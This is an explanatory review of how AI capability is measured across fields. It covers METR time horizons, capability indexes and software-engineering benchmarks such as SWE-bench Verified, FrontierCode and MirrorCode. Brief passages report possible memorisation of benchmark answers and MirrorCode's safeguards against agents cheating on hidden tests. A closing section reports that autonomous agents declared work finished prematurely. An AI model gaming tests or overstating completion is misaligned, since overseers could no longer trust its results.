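None of this supports a large lead for programming over science questions or mathematics. The comparison with computer use and driving supports the Coding-first view more, but how much depends on how long those fields would take to catch up.

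### From a gap in length to a lag in months

A 50-fold gap between two horizons is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the field behind needs about 23 months to reach the leading field's current level. The lag is 21 months for a 40-fold gap and 27 months for a 100-fold gap. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind the leading group.

If both fields keep the same doubling time, this lag stays constant, and computer use would reach both 100-minute and month-long tasks about two years after software did. That is compatible with the Same-time view, which allows for some spread. It would also mean two years of rapid change in programmers' work before similar change reached people whose jobs consist of clicking through office software.

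Slower growth has a much larger effect. Suppose two fields both have horizons of 100 minutes, but one doubles every four months and the other every 20, as Tesla's did. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 100 times longer, or 6.6 doublings away. The first field reaches it in 27 months and the second in 133, a lag of almost nine years. Each further doubling adds 16 months to the lag, so it grows without limit.

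A field that is behind can also catch up, but slowly. If its time horizon started 50 times shorter than the leader's and doubled every three months while the leader's doubled every four, it would need more than five and a half years to draw level. One reader of *Cross-domain time horizon* saw signs of catching up, because fields with lower starting points had mostly grown faster. Kwa and Cheng could not tell whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because OSWorld was almost their only example.

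### Weak points of the comparison

The assumed slope, β, can distort both the estimated time horizon and its growth rate. Suppose a system completes 80 percent of the tasks on a benchmark where every task takes 20 minutes. With a β of 0.6, its horizon is about 100 minutes. If the true β is 1.2, the horizon is only about 45 minutes. LiveCodeBench's true slope is well above 0.6, so when METR applied the shortcut there as a check, the result greatly overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

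The human times are uncertain, particularly for programming. Kwa estimated the LiveCodeBench times from memory of his interview practice and was not confident in them. The times also describe different kinds of people. METR's contractors were skilled professionals new to the task, the SWE-bench estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, and the mathematics times assume someone among roughly the top 250 AIME contestants in the United States. A 100-minute horizon in two fields therefore does not prove that AI has reached the same human level in both.

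METR also did not choose its fields at random. Researchers tend to build benchmarks from problems that AI is likely to solve soon. They also choose tasks that are cheap to run and score, and companies can easily train models on such tasks. Kwa and Cheng pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, need skills that are mostly missing from their data. A commenter on the preliminary version wanted the study to cover lawyers, doctors and accountants. The study could have found broadly similar results across fields partly because of the kinds of tasks that become benchmarks.

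In some fields, longer tasks are not much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes of video, but a person can find the relevant scene without watching the whole video. Kwa and Cheng tested whether irrelevant footage explained the weak link between length and difficulty. They ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much footage each answer needs. The model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time the needed footage doubled, and the true effect could have been zero.

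The problem also occurs within programming. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs with real prices, which should roughly track the hours of work each job takes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not depend significantly on price. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the time horizon, Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

AI's time horizon in one field can be a poor guide to its horizon in others. Epoch AI reported an estimate by researcher Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Generalizing from chess would have led people to expect machines to do a day's office work decades ago.

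### Longer software horizons and the limits of the test

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On these tasks, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes.

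The time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, and this alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The lag implied by a gap in time horizons depends heavily on the doubling time. A 50-fold gap corresponds to a lag of about 36 months if horizons double every 196 days, and about 16 months if they double every 89 days. Past software horizons also provide a rough check that doesn't assume a steady rate. OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes, about 35 times that of GPT-4 two years earlier. A field with a time horizon 50 times shorter than software's in spring 2025 was therefore more than two years behind.

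METR was running out of hard tasks. It had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and none took more than 30 hours. Alexander Barry reported in a March analysis (METR, 2026) that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when he left out the publicly available tasks.

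Barry also found that Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 if he counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The added successes lowered the horizon because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit odd failures on easy tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

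The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applied the same method to cybersecurity. Its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI reports time horizons at 80 percent success in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with a limit on how much text a model may process per task. It estimated in November 2025 that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

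AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data at the same success rate. AI was thus improving at similar speeds in cybersecurity and software, but cybersecurity is close enough to programming that this only weakly supports the Same-time view. AISI also lacked hard enough tasks. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the limit on text, AISI could not calculate horizons at all.

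### Whether length measures difficulty

Converting a gap between time horizons into a lag assumes that each doubling of the horizon represents a similar gain in ability. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the systems' successes and failures, then compared it with how long the task takes humans.

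Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that allowed for this flat stretch predicted held-out results better on all 12 of the researchers' measures. They did not dispute the exponential growth. When they converted their ability estimates to METR's scale, the two series nearly matched.

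In 2025, time horizons were roughly 2 minutes for computer use and 100 minutes for software, a gap that spans this flat stretch. If computer-use tasks had the same pattern, much of the gap would be easier to close than a count of doublings suggests. But nobody has established that they do, and later evidence points to a different pattern. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder set of computer tasks, found that agents needed more steps on tasks that took people longer, but that their success followed human time less closely than their step count did. Among tasks that a skilled user could finish in under 30 minutes, only 11.1 percent were easy for agents and 44.4 percent were hard, because the agents struggled to see and operate the screen.

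Researchers also disagree about why success falls with task length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its chance of success would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, called its half-life. A system with a 100-minute half-life would complete about 6 percent of 400-minute tasks, compared with 23 percent under METR's curve. Ord later concluded from new analyses that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

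*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows why neither reading follows from the horizon data. The risk of failure might fall as an AI works through each task, or some tasks might suit an AI better than others of the same length. The second explanation has some direct support from METR, which reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A field's horizon therefore depends heavily on its mix of tasks, even when they all take people the same amount of time.

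*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 kinds of task from the US government's catalogue of occupations. It included only tasks where such models might save time. Workers with relevant experience judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. They judged 60 percent of answers acceptable overall and 55.6 percent in computer and mathematical jobs. Legal work had the lowest rate, at 49.8 percent, and office support had a rate of 63.9 percent.

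Programming does not lead in these figures, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Computer and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average, compared with about three hours for office support tasks. The models had to reply in at most 700 words, without opening files or running code, so the test left out the agents that handle long programming tasks.

Task length made little difference to success. A tenfold increase in length lowered the acceptance rate by about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60%. Mertens and colleagues found a slope four times as steep when they refitted METR's data. They could not distinguish the slope from zero in about half of their 22 occupation groups. Even the steepest group's slope, converted to METR's units, gives a β of about 0.12, less than half of METR's cut-off of 0.25. By that standard, none of the groups has a meaningful time horizon.

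A nearly flat curve also makes progress look deceptively fast. Mertens and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, but in the same data the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. The two figures are consistent because a small rise in success moves a flat curve's crossing point to much longer tasks. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. Doubling times can show which of two fields is improving faster only if success falls with task length at a similar rate in both.

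### Horizons and ordinary work

Almost all the software tasks behind these horizons are self-contained, and a computer can check whether AI has completed them. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier and that AI completes far shorter tasks there than METR's chart implies. He writes that the horizon at 80 percent success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If he is right, METR's figures overstate how close AI is to human level in software engineering. It is less clear whether this changes the order in which AI reaches human level in different fields, since AI may also do worse in real legal or scientific work than on benchmarks.

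METR has begun to include messier tasks. Its latest measurements were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, a part of AI research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

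## Capability indexes that separate software engineering from other skills

To compare time horizons, researchers need to know how long each task takes people, and nobody has measured this for most benchmarks. Epoch AI avoids the problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It also calculates one version for only software engineering and another for only mathematics. If coding were a separate ability that could improve faster than the others, a model's coding results should often differ from what its other results predict.

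### How the index works

Most models have scores on only a few of the available benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the index using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit exams of different difficulty. Suppose an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, but a third model has scores on one benchmark from each. The third model's results show how much harder the new benchmark is than the old one, which makes it possible to compare the other two. The index does this for all models and benchmarks at once by looking for the numbers that best reproduce every known score.

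Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

As with METR's curve for time horizons, the expected score is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the slope is 0.21, and raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 points of ability. On WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, the slope is 0.08 and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

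The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 percent, because ability is hard to estimate from scores near the extremes.

In the 1 September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

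A benchmark's difficulty on this scale depends only on how well AI models do on it, not on how well people do, so the index alone cannot show that AI has reached human level in any field.

### Whether coding scores follow the others

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI tested this with rank correlation, which is 1 if models rank in the same order on two benchmarks, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

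Epoch AI's description of its analysis reverses these two figures and gives the number of benchmarks as 15, while the summary gives 17. The summary is almost certainly right about the correlations, because Epoch AI's newsletter has them in the same order and it would be strange if coding benchmarks correlated more strongly with mathematics benchmarks than with one another.

Models rank almost as similarly on a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark as they do on two coding benchmarks. This is evidence against a separate coding ability, but weaker evidence than it seems. Newer models beat much older ones at almost everything, which raises both correlations.

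A high correlation between two tests across models of different ages can hide opposite rankings among models of the same age. Suppose two models come out in each of four years, and every newer model beats every older one on both a coding test and a law test. If the model that scores higher on coding each year scores lower on law, the rank correlation across all eight is still about 0.90. Epoch AI's data have the same weakness. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024.

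Correlations also can't show whether all models are better at coding than at other skills. If every model coded at a professional level but argued law at a schoolchild's level, the models could still rank in the same order on both skills. The correlation between the rankings would then be 1, even though the Coding-first view was right.

Another approach is factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain the pattern of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation. Other studies found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models with separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, and a 2024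 analysis with a general factor and another for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) identified four abilities, associated with benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, common sense and mixed reasoning.

None of these factors is programming. Its absence means little in the 2024 analysis, because the scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had no programming tests.

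METR's software time horizons provide a more direct check. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60 percent of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the rest. The index explained 85 percent of the variation, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62 percent. SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have.

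A model's general score therefore predicted how long a software task it could complete better than its score on a software benchmark did. We would expect this if coding were mostly general ability. But Ho and colleagues had only about 26 models, and SWE-bench Verified is noisy and has some faulty tests.

### Where Claude differs from other models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing general ability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of the remaining variation.

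The general component captured about half of the variation. It gave positive weights to all benchmarks, with similar weights across fields: 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for the contest mathematics of Mock AIME and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI named the next component "Claudiness" because five Claude models scored highest on it. GPT-5 scored lowest. This component was borderline significant, and the remaining components looked like noise.

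Ho and colleagues describe Claudiness as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The weights, however, suggest that Claude's distinctive strength in these data was working through many steps with tools, which helps with programming but also with other office work. The largest weight, 0.42, belongs to a benchmark of office work in a simulated company, and two tests of operating a computer have weights of 0.37 and 0.35. SWE-bench Verified is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights.

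The field versions of the index measure software more directly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each benchmark keeps its difficulty and slope from the general index, and Epoch AI re-estimates the model's ability from software benchmarks alone or mathematics benchmarks alone, using at least two. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

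Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied this to Anthropic's models in May 2026. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, scored higher in software engineering than in general capability. They scored lower in mathematics than in general capability, but this gap may be closing. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores, a difference of less than a month of progress at the recent rate.

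Ho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on individual benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general score predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, so the result suggests that a developer can improve a model more in one field than in others by working on that field. Epoch AI uses the pattern to compare two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want versatile models. Scores would look much the same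 in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

If progress in each field depends on how much effort developers put into it (the contingent case), programming could reach human level well before other fields by getting much more of that effort. In the deep case, fields should improve together whatever developers do.

The Claude result doesn't show that this is happening, because Claude's software score is high only relative to other companies' models. If every company had prioritized coding to the same extent, all their models would be unusually good at it, and none would stand out on the software index.

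### Why the field scores cannot show which field improved faster

Epoch AI warns that the software and mathematics indexes cannot show which field improved faster, because its method scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. To illustrate, suppose someone tested three models on a true scale of ability in each field, where a working professional scores 100.

| Model (invented figures) | True software ability | True mathematical ability | Software index | Mathematics index |
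|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fixed at 130 | 20 | 20 | 130 | 130 |
| The model fixed at 150 | 80 | 30 | 150 | 150 |
| A later model | 110 | 35 | 160 | 160 |

Software ability has risen by 90 points and passed the professional level, while mathematical ability has risen by 15 and is still far below it. Both indexes have risen by 30, so they do not show that the Coding-first view is correct in this example.

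The indexes would still show a sudden change. If the later model's true mathematical ability were 40 instead of 35, its mathematics index would be 170, a jump relative to software. The indexes can also show one company's models falling behind or catching up in a field, which is how Epoch AI noticed that Claude was improving in mathematics relative to its general score.

The general index also hides differences in how fast skills improve. If scores on coding benchmarks climb quickly while general ability rises slowly, the fit can account for this by giving those benchmarks steep slopes. The faster progress then shows up only in the benchmarks' parameters, because the index has no separate score for coding ability.

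Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures, not all of which depend on this rescaling. Progress on three of them (the general index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index) sped up when reasoning models arrived. On these three, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI cautions that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so other fields may not have sped up as much.

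The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is also a programming benchmark, but it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. If the difference is real, some programming skills improved at different rates from others.

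The emphasis on programming and mathematics also makes the correlations harder to interpret, because the "general" score is partly made up of coding results. Some agreement between coding and general ability is therefore built in. An index with more law, management or medicine might correlate less with coding.

### Four skills and a human scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the index by treating groups of them, called tiers, as test-takers. The tiers range from the average person to committees of experts. One tier, the skilled generalist, is an able person working outside their own specialty, such as someone with a doctorate in another subject. The lab's earlier version placed all the tiers and the models on one scale. Reaching the domain-expert level on that scale meant that a model matched experts' accuracy on closed-ended test questions, not that it matched their performance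 at work.

A single ability scale could not represent the results properly. Most people solve nearly all of the simplest visual puzzles but do no better than chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the opposite. In September 2026 the lab therefore replaced the single scale with four.

In the new model, each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights that set how much each ability counts. The model multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results and subtracts the benchmark's difficulty. It then converts the total into an expected score using an S-shaped curve like Epoch AI's and a guessing adjustment like METR's.

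Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a formula in which a model needs every ability a benchmark tests, but the calculation did not converge.

Even the additive version needed help to produce a consistent result, because only 6 percent of the possible scores existed and the average test-taker had about six. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of skills.

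The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first was that higher human tiers are at least as good as lower ones at every skill, so a domain expert could never be worse than a skilled generalist. With this assumption alone, the runs still disagreed. The second was that each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, would improve on the one before, and by more if more time had passed, though the data could override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills, and the resulting model predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

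| Skill | Benchmarks that define it most clearly | Best AI at the end of August 2026 | Projected crossing dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human tier | Already crossed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with the skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
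| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Above the average person, below domain experts | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar tests | Unknown, because nobody ran current models on the main tests | None |

No separate coding skill appears in the model. It groups SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software projects, with the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance projects. It groups FrontierMath with the science questions. The model therefore separates long tasks from difficult questions, and software engineering is one kind of long task. If this is right, AI that becomes good at software projects should become good at other long computer work at around the same time, as the Same-time view predicts.

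But the lab reported fits with only one, three and four skills. With more skills and more data, software engineering might separate from other long tasks as its own skill. The agentic benchmarks are mostly new, so they cover a short period in which the same few models may have improved at everything.

The dates in the table look widely spread, mainly because of science. In the lab's data, every model since 2023 scores above the human tiers in science, although no 2023 model was a better scientist than the experts. The best AI score on the hazardous chemistry questions was 80.9 percent, compared with 43.3 percent for people with a doctorate in the field. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 94.6 and 81.2 percent. As the lab points out, these tests reward remembering facts from across a whole subject, and few specialists know all of their subject.

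In the lab's main projections, AI reaches or exceeds expert level in agentic work and in abstract puzzles within a few months of each other in 2027, which is close enough to fit the Same-time view. The projections extend the trend of the last year and a half, and the lab made them just before GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026.

The ten runs that produced the same four skills differed in where they placed the human tiers on them. Six produced the dates above. The other four placed the tiers lower on agentic work, so that AI would soon pass all of them, and higher on abstract puzzles, where AI would still be below the average person. Both sets of results fit the scores equally well. Even in the first six runs, some of the 95 percent intervals span years, extending as late as 2035.

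More human data would narrow this range, because some tiers depend on very few people. On the hardest questions of the MATH benchmark, the skilled generalist score of 40 percent comes from one computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics. The domain expert score of 90 percent comes from one student with three IMO gold medals. The average person's score on the visual physics test comes from three volunteers.

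The list of human scores contains no programming benchmark. The clearest human result for agentic work is a success rate of about 72 percent on OSWorld, achieved by people who did not know the software. The lab's model therefore had to estimate where experts fall on the agentic scale, using their results on other kinds of tests and the rule that experts cannot be worse than generalists. Its mid-2027 date is not an estimate of when AI will match expert software engineers, because no engineers took the software tests.

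## Whole software projects and the distance to human engineers

Engineers rarely take the software benchmarks, so researchers compare AI with them indirectly. Some run AI's code through the tests that engineers wrote for their own fixes. Others ask maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, which of AI's changes they would accept, or estimate how long an engineer would take to write a program by hand. Economists count what developers produce with AI's help. The standard in each case is a working professional, and AI is much closer to it on some parts of the job than on others.

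### Fixing faults that someone has described

In 2023 researchers at Princeton University released SWE-bench, which many later tests imitate. It has 2,294 problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model receives a user's report of a fault and the code as it was before the fault was fixed, and has to change the code. The model succeeds if its code passes the tests that came with the human developer's fix. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems.

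OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a smaller set of 500 problems that people had checked, all from Python projects. Scores on it became the usual headline figure for a new model's coding ability. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that collects such results, reported a score of 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the testing company Vals AI obtained the same figure.

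Better programming explains only part of this rise, because the second set is cleaner than the first and the software around a model also affects its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organization upgraded the tools, environments and text limits in its version of the test in February 2026, and that key models did significantly better when it ran them again.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified that same month and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

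These findings make the highest scores hard to trust. If 59.4 percent of the 138 problems are faulty, the set of 500 contains 82 faulty problems, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6 percent. Fable 5 solved 475 problems, or 95.0 percent, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have happened to write solutions that the tests accept, or it may have memorized the original fixes. Either way, the difference between a score of 88 and a score of 95 is weak evidence of which model is the better programmer.

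The climb from about 2 percent to above 80 is harder to dismiss because agents also do well on code they are unlikely to have memorised. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the data company Snowflake took 65 changes its engineers had already made. Nearly all came from its own codebase, which has 17 million lines excluding tests, mostly in Java and C++. Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three tries.

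Snowflake's engineers had solved all 65, so the agent came close to their level on these tasks. But on new work, an engineer would have no hidden tests to show which of the agent's three tries was right, and single tries failed more often. Agents passed 80 percent of trials on changes in Java alone and 55 percent on changes that spanned Java and C++. Snowflake was comparing its own coding agent with competitors' agents in this test.

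The best agents are near the level of a working professional when the code has a specification and good tests. They are less consistent when a change crosses several parts of a large system.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

A code change can pass every test and still be unfit for use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined how AI agents from early 2025 did on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it stood, because its test coverage, formatting or general quality was poor. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do at real work.

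Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure this difference. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also set the criteria for merging a solution into the project's code. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score for correctness, tests, style and similar qualities.

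Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate, the rate at which its grading accepts bad solutions, is 81 percent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The figure comes from a rival benchmark's developers, but it suggests that tests can accept bad code. OpenAI found the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified, where tests rejected good code.

The second version of the benchmark appeared in October 2026 with larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent. The three models were much closer on the previous version, scoring between 47.6 and 54.6 percent.

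Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. A prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough engineer would fix both. SWE-bench's tests would usually not detect whether the second bug was fixed, because they came with a fix for the reported bug.

A score of 45.5 percent does not mean that Opus 5.5 is halfway to matching a human engineer. Since solutions that fail a blocker score zero and no solution scores more than 100 percent, Opus 5.5 must have cleared the blockers at least 45.5 percent of the time. The standard is also stricter than the one the projects had applied. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, and Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the accepted version had missed. Some professional engineers' work would presumably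 fail this standard too, but Cognition gives no scores for human engineers.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

Most of these tasks involve changing part of an existing program. Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode to find out how large a program AI can write by itself. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented early results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full benchmark followed in June.

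Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 programs for AI to rebuild, including file utilities, cryptographic tools and software for biologists. An agent can run the original program without limit and is given its documentation and some of the tests, but it cannot see the source code or use the internet. To solve the task, its version must exactly match the original's output on every test.

Two precautions make cheating difficult. According to Epoch AI, about 34 percent of the tests are hidden, so an agent cannot pass by storing known answers. The finished program also runs on a system without a copy of the original program, so it cannot run the original and return its output.

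Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score at launch, 56 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run across all models and attempts. Four more had a run that passed over 99 percent of the tests. The benchmark's developers estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent, solving only simple programs such as a calendar.

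Accounts differ on whether AI succeeded with the largest programs. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, every model failed on the most complex tasks. But the paper, as Clark quotes it, lists Apple's configuration language pkl, with 61,000 lines of code, among the successes. AI had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and tidies Python code.

The clearest comparison with an engineer comes from gotree, a program for studying evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it, but did not measure this. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, which would make Opus 4.7 roughly 6 to 49 times as fast. The best AI versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so gotree does not count as solved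 under the benchmark's rule.

All the programs are open source, so models had probably seen the source code of many of them in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that it did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain most of the successes.

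A reader of the newsletter in which Epoch AI announced the benchmark also objected that the programs are largely collections of small standard functions, so an agent can write them one at a time without much overall design. That may be true of many command-line tools, which do one job per command. But the agent never sees how the original program is structured, so it still has to work out a structure for the whole program.

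MirrorCode also differs from ordinary software engineering in that the original program fully specifies what the new one should do. No customer supplies a specification that complete, and an engineer starting a new product may spend months finding out what the specification should be. The benchmark therefore measures how well AI can write code to a full specification on a very large scale.

Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard with different rules and warns that its scores can't be compared directly with those in the paper. Epoch AI leaves out the smallest programs and has models rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each attempt may last up to seven days. The benchmark is still not fully solved under these rules.

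### Months of work with little supervision

Larger projects give some idea of how AI performs when it has to decide what to do next. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on aims, tools and measures of progress, then let a system of agents work almost entirely on its own.

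He estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. In one project, their program matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, he expected the program to be impressive but still mostly worse than the best open-source one. The code was low quality.

Greenblatt attributes the success to how easily the agents could check their work. They write a set of tests, change the program, run the tests and repeat. An agent that makes a poor choice usually discovers it and can try again, so mistakes rarely ruin the project. He thought the agents' time horizon for 50 percent success was about 20 times as long on such tasks as on METR's tasks. But he thought their time horizon for 90 percent success on such tasks was only hours or days.

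The agents' judgement was worse than their persistence. They chose poor priorities fairly often and tended to declare the work finished before trying difficult improvements. Greenblatt had to remind them which measures mattered and tell them to clean up their code, although his instructions already covered this. He expected 15 minutes of human advice every day or so to help a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

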